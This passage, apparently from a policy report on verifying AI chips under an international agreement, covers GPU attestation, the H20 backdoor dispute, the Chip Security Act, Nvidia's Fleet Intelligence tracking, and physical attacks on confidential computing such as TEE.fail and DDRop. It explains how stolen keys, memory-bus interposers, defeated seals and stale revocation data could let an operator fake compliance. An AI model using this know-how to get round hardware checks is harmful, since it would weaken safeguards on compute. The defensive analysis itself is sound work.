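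The substitutes in the last column would take work. The states could make their own reference values by loading approved firmware onto a few GPUs, recording the measurements and requiring all the other GPUs to match. They might need Nvidia to explain which measurements can differ between healthy GPUs. A match would still not rule out a hidden function.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who sees the GPU's report | Who decides whether it passes | Who could pass a false report | What happens if Nvidia's services are unreachable |
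|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's remote service | The customer and Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | No new tokens |
| Intel Trust Authority, without its local option | The customer, Intel and Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia or Intel | Intel returns an error |
| Local verifier | The customer | The customer's software | Nvidia, through false certificates or reference values | The verifier uses saved data or stops |

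### Working without an internet connection

Some sensitive data centres have an air gap, meaning that no network connects them to the outside world. A local verifier can work there with saved copies of Nvidia's data. Two states might agree to renew the copies once a month:

1. On 1 March, engineers from both states use a computer outside the site to download the reference values and Nvidia's signed statements about the status of the certificates.
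2. They check Nvidia's signatures, and each state records a hash of the files so that it can detect any later change.
3. They write the files to a disc that no one can alter and carry it into the data centre.
4. The inspecting state's verifier loads the disc and uses the state's own copy of the root certificate.
5. During March, the verifier sends nonces to the GPUs and compares their reports with the files on the disc. Only the results leave the site.

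The main risk is that the files go out of date. Suppose a thief extracts a device key on 4 March, and Nvidia discovers the theft and revokes the certificate the next day. The disc still lists the certificate as good, so a laptop with the stolen key could pass every check until the next disc arrives on 1 April, 27 days after the revocation. The verifier would also keep accepting firmware that Nvidia had withdrawn because of a security flaw.

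The operating state might supply an old disc on purpose. An online verifier can rule out old answers by including a nonce when it asks about a certificate's status, and the sample token has a field that records whether the nonce in the answer matched. A saved answer can't contain a nonce the verifier has just chosen, so an offline verifier has to skip this test and rely on the answer's date. An operator could defeat that date check by setting the clock back. The inspecting state should therefore bring both the disc and the clock, and reject files older than an agreed limit.

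Expiry dates help identify some stale files, but not the most dangerous ones. In Intel's sample, the certificates behind the reference values expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificate chain has a listed expiry date of 31 December 9999. In effect, only revocation can invalidate a stolen GPU key, and an isolated site receives revocation updates late.

In *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a developer complains that anyone using Nvidia's local verifier must manage revocation lists, reference values and certificates by hand. The developer, who says they are fairly new to GPUs, found no guidance on how often to refresh saved copies and asks who should control them.

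For a state that distrusts the chipmaker, however, a delay can be useful. Its engineers can study a fixed set of files before accepting them, whereas a live service could change its answers overnight. Nvidia also couldn't use a sudden revocation to make a rival's data centre appear non-compliant during a crisis, because the revocation wouldn't reach the site until the next disc arrived. The two states would need a procedure for emergencies, such as a phone call followed by an extra disc that both had signed.

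### The dispute over the H20

Control over such checks had become a diplomatic issue by 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that building in backdoors would give hackers a weakness to exploit. He contrasted backdoors with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature.

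The regulator published no technical evidence, and none seems to have emerged since. But an attestation could not have settled the dispute, because approved firmware produces the approved measurements even if it contains a backdoor.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the tracking proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The bill would require exporters to have some way of checking where advanced AI chips are. The options include data centre inspections, written declarations by companies, and signals that a GPU sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

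The bill does not necessarily require anything in the chip itself. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which the security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to choose which to require. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable enough for a smuggler to prepare for them.

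Also in March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

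By then, the bill had become part of negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators planned to add it to the defence bill, along with two other measures against China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add all three measures, and that the last senator whose approval they needed had given it.

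House Republicans released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, says the bill would ban licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in China and several other countries, and would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The report does not mention location tracking. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

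### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some customers

On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs, and that the Commerce Department uses the records in its audits. In attestation terms, a GPU in a Malaysian data centre, for example, is the attester, Nvidia runs the verifier, and the US government is a relying party.

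Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 and says it monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and open source, and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites. Two weeks before the announcement, the Commerce Department had issued rules to stop customers from getting around export controls by using GPUs remotely. The rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

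According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool assesses location from data about the server and from communication delays. Delays limit how far away a GPU can be because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a GPU returns a fresh nonce to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. A GPU in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip, and its operator could add to that minimum but not reduce it.

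A GPU also takes time to sign its answer, and each millisecond of uncertainty about that time adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The test locates whatever device holds the key, so a laptop in Singapore with a copied key could answer for a GPU that had gone to Shenzhen.

### A check on smuggling, or a service to distrust

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which these measures are meant to stop. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

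Fleet Intelligence would probably not catch a stolen GPU reporting from Shanghai, since a smuggler could disconnect it. But if a neocloud had bought 1,000 GPUs and only 900 were reporting, auditors could visit and ask to see the other 100.

Honest companies might find the burden acceptable. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He worried that the wider rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks.

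A foreign buyer can accept the need to stop smuggling and still distrust this method. An American company runs the service, an American agency audits the records, and the new requirement applies only to companies outside the United States. The US government also has some influence over Nvidia's leadership. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's board consulted senior US officials before it reinstated Huang as chief executive in November. The buyer could read the tool's published code but not the GPU's firmware.

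The requirement also weakens the distinction Reber drew in 2025, because a neocloud that must run Fleet Intelligence to meet Nvidia's terms is no longer using optional software under its own control.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further, requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect. Under such a law, the United States could disable a foreign buyer's GPU by refusing a licence, without a secret backdoor. That is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared.

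There is no public evidence that Nvidia can switch off an H20 remotely, or that Fleet Intelligence can disable a GPU. The evidence for complaints about data collection is much stronger, because Nvidia has said openly that it will collect the identities and locations of foreign customers' GPUs for use in US government audits. American politicians don't simply take the company's word either. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman asked whether such companies could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

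Two states could check the locations of GPUs without relying on Nvidia's service. Each could run its own timing servers, send its own nonces to the GPUs, and check the answers against public keys that its engineers had registered in person. Both states would still have to trust that no private key had left its GPU.

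## Tamper-resistant packaging and the theft of keys

An operating state keeps its AI chips in its own buildings for years. A network attacker has to find a flaw in the software, but the operating state can also attach equipment to the circuit board, change the voltage, or cut a chip open in a laboratory, and the inspecting state may never find out.

Commercial designs mostly rely on the physical security of the building to prevent such attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the feature that protects virtual machines on AMD's server processors, assumes that the party hosting the hardware will not carry out invasive physical attacks. It also excludes attacks that leave the chip intact, such as placing a device on the wiring between the processor and its memory. The primer cites recent successes with such devices as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

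The security technologist Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Secure enclaves are another name for trusted execution environments. Who is right depends on the customer. A bank that rents from a large cloud company can rely on that company's guards and its fear of losing business, but an inspecting state can't rely on the host in this way, because the host is the party it suspects.

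### Keys stolen with a $1,000 device

A server's main memory usually sits on removable modules, so data crosses exposed wiring to reach it. Confidential computing encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed in October 2025 that this encryption was not enough, and was presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The researchers watched the encrypted traffic on current servers using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

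They reported four main results:

- They recovered attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.
- With those keys, they could sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection at all.
- They passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads without protection.
- On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to hide the encrypted data from the host.

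The underlying weakness is that the same data at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided this but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design covers up to a terabyte. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

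Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier, both against servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, passively read encrypted memory traffic to attack Intel's older enclaves. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, extracted protected data with a device that cost less than €50.

### How a leak in the host processor undermines the GPU's report

TEE.fail got past Nvidia's attestation without extracting a device key from a GPU. This worked because a GPU's report leaves a gap that the host processor is supposed to fill.

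The GPU's attestation report does not prove which computer the GPU is plugged into, or that the GPU is running the customer's work. A confidential virtual machine on the host links the GPU to that computer and to the work by checking the report, opening an encrypted link to the GPU and sending it the work. The customer trusts this virtual machine because the Intel or AMD processor has attested to its code. In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers call these virtual machines the "trust anchor" of Nvidia's system.

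With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can attest to a virtual machine that doesn't exist. Unprotected software can then pass the customer's nonce to a GPU in another computer and present that GPU's genuine report as its own. Both signatures are valid, but the customer's data goes to an unprotected machine.

A state operating the servers could use the same trick to claim falsely that their hosts were running approved logging software. It couldn't use the trick to invent GPUs, since a real GPU still has to sign each nonce. The trick also wouldn't change the measurements in the GPU's report, so logging code in the GPU's firmware would be less exposed than logging code in the host's driver.

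The wiring between GPUs is also exposed, and in one Nvidia operating mode it carries unencrypted data. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise that data, but notes that equipment for reading it may be hard to obtain because Nvidia's link technology is proprietary. That would slow a hobbyist much more than a state with its own electronics industry.

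### No fix for current servers

Intel and AMD both said that TEE.fail fell outside the protection they had promised. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigations. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside a laboratory, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

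In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a cheaper attack, using a device that takes minutes to install and is built from $159 worth of parts. The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The encryption hides the data but doesn't let the processor check whether it is the latest version. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to interfere actively with DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers, rather than only observe its traffic.

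On an Intel server, the researchers started a virtual machine of their choice and gave it the recorded measurement of a trusted one. The processor then issued a valid report with the false measurement. Measured boot is supposed to prevent this, but it failed on a genuine, fully updated processor. The researchers had not stolen a key, so there was none to revoke. An operating state could use this attack to run altered logging software under an approved measurement.

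In *TEE Anchor*, a proposal from a Japanese confidential computing company, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for hardware fixes unrealistic and suggests proving who looks after the machine. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor in its guarded buildings, and a verifier rejects any processor without a certificate. Chuang and colleagues report that several services moved towards similar checks after TEE.fail.

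These checks stop an attacker at home from posing as a reputable data centre, but they work only if the data centre's operator is honest. An inspecting state could adapt the idea by keeping its own list of the processors in declared servers, so that keys from other machines would be useless. It would still need a way to stop the state operating the listed servers from attacking them.

### Three kinds of physical protection

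Physical defences make a device hard to open, leave a mark when someone opens it, or erase its keys. They differ most in how soon the inspecting state learns of an attack.

| Defence | Effect of an attack | When the inspecting state finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-open package | The attacker loses time and may destroy the chip | Possibly never |
| Tamper-evident seal | The seal breaks or changes | At the next inspection, if the attacker has not repaired or replaced the seal |
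| Key-erasing enclosure | The device loses its keys | When the device next fails to attest |

A manufacturer can make a package hard to open by embedding the electronics in tough resin or covering sensitive circuits with a metal layer. Some attacks approach a chip from the back, where less wiring is in the way. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection for that side into the silicon, apparently for its Versal line of configurable chips and not its large data-centre GPUs.

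Such barriers are less effective against a state that can use up many identical chips for practice. A tougher chip package also doesn't protect memory modules that plug into the board outside it, which is where TEE.fail and DDRop intervened.

### How quickly people defeated seals

A seal on a server's lid could address that weakness, because someone has to open the server to install a device like DDRop's. The seal only has to show an inspector that somebody has opened the lid, so it doesn't have to withstand force.

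From the 1990s, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how well seals reveal tampering. To defeat a seal, a tester had to open it and repair or replace it so that the usual inspection would miss the change. The team defeated more than 200 kinds of seal, including some used in nuclear safeguards, mostly with simple tools that almost anyone could buy. One practised person usually needed only a few minutes, and many seals took less than a minute.

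Expensive electronic seals did not reliably do better than cheap ones. Johnston's team also found that small changes could often block an attack, particularly training inspectors to look for signs of that specific attack. A seal's security therefore depends heavily on the person checking it. An inspector who compares a random pattern of reflective flakes with an earlier photograph is much more likely to notice a good copy than one who glances at a serial number.

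Ordinary repairs also break seals. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If one server in 20 needs opening for repair each year, technicians will break about 12 seals a week. The operating state could hide an attack among those repairs unless an inspector attended each one or the rules required technicians to replace the whole server instead of opening it.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

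Hardware security modules often have a more active defence. A typical design has four parts:

1. **A sensing mesh.** Several layers of fine conducting tracks surround the circuit board on every side.
2. **A monitor.** A small circuit measures the mesh continuously and raises an alarm if a drill or blade changes its electrical properties.
3. **A battery.** This keeps the monitor running when the device is unplugged, so an attacker can't simply switch it off first.
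4. **Erasable memory.** The keys sit in memory that needs power to hold its contents. On an alarm, the monitor overwrites them and cuts the power.

The erasure has to finish before the attacker can interfere with it. Cold makes this type of memory hold its contents longer after the power is cut, so designers include a temperature sensor. The monitor also needs a clock and power supply that the attacker can't stop from outside. The Chypnosis attack on AMD's configurable chips, for example, froze the clock while secrets were still in the circuit.

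An H100 could not use this method without changes because it stores its device key in fuses, which keep their contents without power. A designer would have to move the key into erasable memory or have the alarm burn the remaining fuses to make the key unreadable.

Erasing the key stops the chip from attesting but not from computing, and a treaty might require more than that. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests encrypting something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware, so that destroying the key also makes the chip unusable. A false alarm would then ruin a working chip.

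### What a level 4 certificate tests

The US standard for equipment that guards keys, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical security. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. At level 3, a module must also erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. At level 4, it must erase them when someone tries to break in from any direction, including through a solid wall.

An accredited laboratory tries to break through a level 4 enclosure and checks that the module erases its unprotected keys at once. It also raises and lowers the temperature and voltage beyond their normal ranges and checks that the module either shuts down or erases its keys. The manufacturer must protect the module against deliberately induced faults, such as a sudden change in voltage that makes a processor skip a step.

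IBM has sold modules certified to level 4 of earlier versions of the standard, so such an enclosure is possible for small devices. But the certificate applies only to the model the laboratory examined, and it means that a commercial laboratory's methods failed to defeat the enclosure. A national laboratory might have better methods and several years to try them. A certificate also does not show whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the keys.

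### Enclosures that produce the key

If the battery runs down while a device is in storage, the device loses its keys. A newer kind of enclosure needs no battery because it acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF). The design in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) is a foil with two layers of electrodes between two shielding layers. Each time the device starts, it measures how strongly the electrodes couple to one another and derives a key from the results.

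As with a PUF on a chip, the device stores no key while it is off. Cutting the foil changes the measurements, so the device can't produce the key the next time it starts.

The foil's measurements also change with temperature, and the device must correct for these changes without correcting the effects of an attack. Suppose it uses a code that repairs up to five wrong bits in each block of 255. If heat changes three bits and a very fine hole changes two more, the code repairs all five and the device starts. If the hole changes three bits instead, the key is lost. A designer who corrects more errors to allow for a wider range of temperatures therefore also lets a slightly larger hole go undetected.

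While the device is running, the key is already in its circuits, so the foil alone can't protect it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that producing a key this way may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, and suggests adding active sensors that respond in about a millisecond.

### Fitting an enclosure around an AI server

An H100 can use up to 700 watts, while a plug-in security module uses a few tens of watts at most. Almost all of that power becomes heat, which the enclosure has to let out without leaving an opening for a probe. A metal cooling plate could form part of the wall, but an attacker might drill through it, so the mesh would have to run beneath the plate, and each extra layer between the chip and the plate makes cooling harder. A GPU's temperature also changes with its workload, which is a problem for a foil whose measurements depend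 on temperature.

Enclosing the whole server would avoid putting a mesh between each chip and its cooling plate, and protect the memory modules. But cables and coolant pipes would have to pass through the wall, and the mesh would cover a much larger area. Replacing a failed memory module would erase the keys, and engineers from both states might have to provision the server again.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the price of the enclosures. At an assumed $1,000 each, enclosures for 12,500 servers would cost $12.5 million, a small sum next to the servers, which can cost several hundred thousand dollars each. If each enclosure had a 0.1% chance of erasing its keys by mistake in a given year, about 12 servers a year would suddenly stop attesting, and the inspecting state would have to investigate each one as a possible violation.

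Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a key-erasing enclosure that could resist attack by a state, but expect early versions to compromise on security. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published independent test of such an enclosure around a working AI server.

### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

The argument for settling for evidence of tampering is that attacking chips one at a time is expensive. Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states with semiconductor laboratories. For companies and non-state groups, protection should make cheating more expensive than complying. A state could open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible, so against states it would be enough for an attack to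 leave traces that inspectors can find.

That is probably right about attacks that require a focused ion beam and weeks of laboratory time, but it is less convincing for attacks on a server's memory. If a technician needs one hour per server, fifty technicians working 40 hours a week could attack all 12,500 servers in just over six weeks. If the state needed only 1,000 servers for a forbidden training run, they could finish in three days. Scale then gives little protection, and the agreement depends on inspectors noticing the traces.

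Inspectors also have to notice tampering in time. Suppose they visit every three months, and the operating state breaks the seals the day after a visit. It could train a forbidden model for almost 90 days before anyone saw the damage. The inspectors would then have clear proof of a violation, but the state would already have the model. Nuclear inspectors plan their schedules around a similar concern, that a state could build a weapon between visits.

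An enclosure that erases its keys provides evidence much sooner. If each server must attest every hour, an attack that triggers the erasure will cause a missed attestation within the hour, wherever the inspector is. For this purpose, the enclosure only has to be very hard to enter without erasing the keys.

Treaties can therefore do without perfect tamper-proofing, as Ansari argues, but ordinary seals and occasional visits are a weak substitute. The standard should be that evidence of a violation arrives before the violator benefits from it. A treaty would also have to specify what happens when a server stops attesting, because a state that expects no consequences has little reason to avoid leaving evidence.

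### What breaking samples can show

An inspecting state can check the manufacturer's description of an enclosure by picking some at random after delivery and testing them in its own laboratory. Its engineers can try to break in, time how long the keys take to erase, look for keys that survived, and cut the enclosure apart to compare it with the design. The inspector must choose the samples, since the operating state could otherwise hand over good ones and keep the defective ones.

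Testing a random sample of enclosures, like random checks for swapped chips, works well for defects that vary between units. If 3% of a large batch lacked a working sensor, testing 100 random enclosures would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one defective unit.

Testing more samples cannot give the same confidence about an attack that the testers haven't thought of. A design weakness is present in every unit, so an attack that defeats one enclosure may defeat all of them, but testers who don't know the attack will see 10,000 enclosures pass. The memory encryption in the Intel servers used in the TEE.fail experiments worked as Intel had designed it, and comparing them with other servers of the same model would have revealed no defect.

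The operating state can test the same enclosures itself and has no reason to announce a success. The inspecting state might stay quiet too, because an attack that extracts keys could also help its spies read a rival's data. The two states could publish the design and pay outside researchers to break it, which would make it more likely that someone disclosed a weakness. A long period without a successful attack would be some evidence of strength, but memory encryption on servers also seemed safe from anyone without expensive equipment until researchers built the cheap device.

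## Recovering when attestation keys are compromised

No package or enclosure is certain to keep a key secret, so a treaty needs a plan for recovering after someone extracts one. Verifiers have to stop accepting the old key (revocation), and genuine chips need new keys or certificates (re-provisioning). Re-provisioning is usually harder, because a chip would normally introduce its new key by signing it with the old one, and a thief who has the old key can also use it to sign a key made on a laptop.

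What the states can repair depends on what they lost:

| What someone has stolen or broken | What to revoke | What can be replaced remotely | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | That key | The key, through a firmware update that makes the chip derive another | Nothing |
| One chip's device key | That chip's identity certificate | Nothing, if the key is in fuses | The chip |
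| The signing key of a factory or model certificate authority | The authority's certificate, and with it every certificate below | The certificates, because the chips' own keys are still secret | Nothing, if a reliable list of genuine keys exists |
| The root key | Every verifier must delete its copy of the root certificate, since no higher authority can revoke it | The root and all the certificates below it | Nothing, unless the chips have the root fixed in their circuitry |
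| Unchangeable boot code | The certificates of every chip that contains it | Only the firmware that runs after it | Every chip that contains it |
| The signature algorithm | Every certificate that uses it | The keys, if the chips support another algorithm | Chips that support only the broken one |

A stolen root key affects far more chips than a stolen device key, yet it can be easier to recover from, because nobody has to touch the chips. A new authority can certify the same public keys again. It needs a list, made before the theft, of which keys belong to real chips, since the thief could have certified any number of laptops as chips and backdated the certificates. An inspecting state that had registered each chip's key in person would already have such a list. Without one, NVIDIA's practice of giving each factory its own authority at least limits the doubt to one factory's products.

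### Revocation lists and online checks

A certificate authority can announce a revocation in two ways. It can publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of all the certificates that verifiers should reject. A verifier downloads the whole list, so the authority doesn't learn which chip the verifier is checking, but the list omits any certificates revoked since it was published. Alternatively, the verifier can ask an online service about a single certificate and get a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

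In NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the sample command for the company's online service leaves out the nonce and turns off verification of the answer. This is harmless for trying out the service, but a verifier that copied the command would accept an old or forged answer.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a revocation check gets no answer. Web browsers have usually accepted the certificate, because otherwise a failure at the status service would make websites unreachable. Under a treaty, that rule would give the state operating the chips a reason to block the answers. Rejecting the certificate would let the chipmaker stop all attestation by switching off its status service. Two states could avoid both problems by keeping a revocation list of their own.

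### Intel's and AMD's keys for each firmware version

If a firmware flaw lets an attacker extract a GPU's attestation key, the chipmaker can fix the flaw, and the updated GPU will derive a new key. But the attacker can still use the old key to sign a report that lists the new firmware's measurements. To detect the forgery, the verifier needs a way to link the old key to the old firmware. The firmware hashes in BlueField-3's certificates would provide that link.

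Intel and AMD tie the keys in their server processors to version numbers instead. Intel calls its process trusted computing base recovery, after the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It works roughly like this:

1. Intel releases an update that fixes the flaw and raises a security version number.
2. The data centre installs the update, and the processor derives a different key for the new number.
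3. Intel supplies a certificate that names both the key and the version.
4. Intel publishes a signed file that says which versions are up to date, out of date or revoked.
5. The verifier looks up the version in that file and decides whether to accept the processor.

Intel had to recover from compromised attestation keys in 2018, after researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract them from its processors. AMD's attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, depends on the version numbers of several pieces of firmware. An AMD service issues the key's certificate for a given chip and set of versions.

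Old firmware must not be able to derive the keys of newer firmware. One way to ensure this is to start from the chip's secret S and hash it more times for older versions:

Version 3: H(S)  Version 2: H(H(S))  Version 1: H(H(H(S)))

Before the firmware runs, other code does the hashing and passes the firmware only the result, which the firmware uses to derive its key. An attacker who exploits version 1 gets the third value but can't reverse the hash to recover the second.

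Returning to old firmware brings back its old key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, warns of the same effect with identity certificates that an owner or tenant issues for a device. Changing the firmware deactivates the certificate, but undoing the change reactivates it, so withdrawing it permanently requires something like a revocation list.

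The company also has to know which public key to certify for each version. In its original design, Intel did this by keeping a copy of a provisioning secret from each processor. An inspecting state that distrusted Intel would therefore face the same problem as with a copied factory key.

### When the thief has the fused secret

Version numbers give no protection against someone who knows S, because that person can do the same hashing as the chip and calculate the key for every version, including those the company has not released yet.

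In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets from which AMD server processors derive their versioned attestation keys. They disturbed the supply voltage while the security processor's read-only program was checking a signature, which made it accept their own code. With the extracted secrets, they could derive valid keys for any firmware version. AMD could not fix the read-only program with an update. A verifier could reject a particular processor's keys, but only if someone knew that an attacker had compromised it this way.

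Issuing a new key also doesn't help if the vulnerability that exposed the old one hasn't been fixed. TEE.fail, for example, worked on fully updated Intel servers, so an attacker could extract a replacement key the same way.

Nvidia's boot code has also had an unfixable flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2018 in the Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch games console. Anyone who connected a suitable USB device could run their own code before the first signature check. Nvidia and Nintendo could not repair consoles already sold, so the fix went only into chips made later. The Tegra X1 is not a data-centre GPU, but a similar flaw in an AI chip could let the owner of any chip of that model bypass the code that takes the first measurement. Adding an owner's secret would not restore confidence, because the same faulty code would handle it.

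### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia had to replace hundreds of thousands of keys after the 2017 Infineon flaw. Its citizens use the chip in their identity card to log in to services and sign documents. The flaw meant that someone with enough computing power could calculate a card's private key from its public key. The main dates come from RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) and RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), both by the country's Information System Authority:

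| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | An international group of researchers tells the authority about the flaw |
| 25 October 2017 | Estonia releases a software update for the cards |
| 31 October 2017 | Large-scale updating starts, with technical problems |
| 3 November 2017 | The police suspend the certificates on 760,000 cards |
| 8 December 2017 | Cardholders have updated about 330,000 cards |
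| End of March 2018 | The total reaches 494,000 |
| 1 April 2018 | Estonia permanently revokes the certificates on nearly 300,000 cards |

The 494,000 made up 95% of the cards that people had used electronically. Most of the others had gone unused for a year. The authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) explains why the repair went well. Cardholders could renew their certificates from any computer with a card reader, and Estonia could suspend certificates, whereas other countries had to revoke them. The card's firmware also contained several cryptographic libraries, so the update could switch to one without the flaw. An AI chip would likewise need to be built with a second algorithm and a way to generate new keys after it leaves the factory.

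The warning system worked less well. The Estonian newspaper Postimees reports in *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* that Austria cancelled its affected certificates in June 2017. Estonia's authority saw a notice about this but at first decided it did not concern the Estonian card. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, claimed to have warned Estonia that June, but Estonian agencies called the information very vague. Another Postimees article, *Cyber lollygagging cost the state millions*, describes a letter about the flaw dated 15 June. A treaty should require chipmakers to tell both states about a flaw at the same time, because a state that learned of it two months before the other could use that time to extract keys.

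Estonia also had the advantage that nearly all the cardholders wanted secure cards. An inspecting state would lack this advantage because the owner of an AI chip might prefer the weak key.

### Microsoft's planned replacement

In 2026 Microsoft replaced three expiring certificates with four new ones. Nobody had stolen the old certificates, which Windows computers had carried in their firmware since 2011 and used to check the software that runs before Windows starts. Microsoft (2025) gives their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

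*Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (Hicks, 2025) confirmed in a November 2026 update that computers without the new certificates still start normally after the old ones expire. But they can't receive new revocation lists for startup software, so they will keep accepting programs that Microsoft later withdraws. A treaty can't rely on expiry to retire a key unless the verifier enforces the expiry date.

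Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls the replacement of Secure Boot certificates one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across Windows. Almost all computers shipped in 2025 already had the new certificates, and most others could get them through ordinary updates. Some first needed new firmware from their manufacturer. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that manufacturers may offer this firmware only during a device's support period.

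Microsoft's *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026) shows that even Microsoft took months to update its own Windows devices, which number about 500,000. Work began in 2024, and a pilot on about 35,000 devices had a 95% success rate. The main effort started in February 2026 and reached 86% of devices after 70 days and 97% by August. Servers were among the difficult cases because the company had incomplete information about them.

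This was close to the best case, since Microsoft wrote the software, controlled the machines and had years of notice. The existing keys were also still secret, so they could authorise the new ones. After a theft, an update signed with the stolen key could come from the thief.

### Why chips need more than one algorithm

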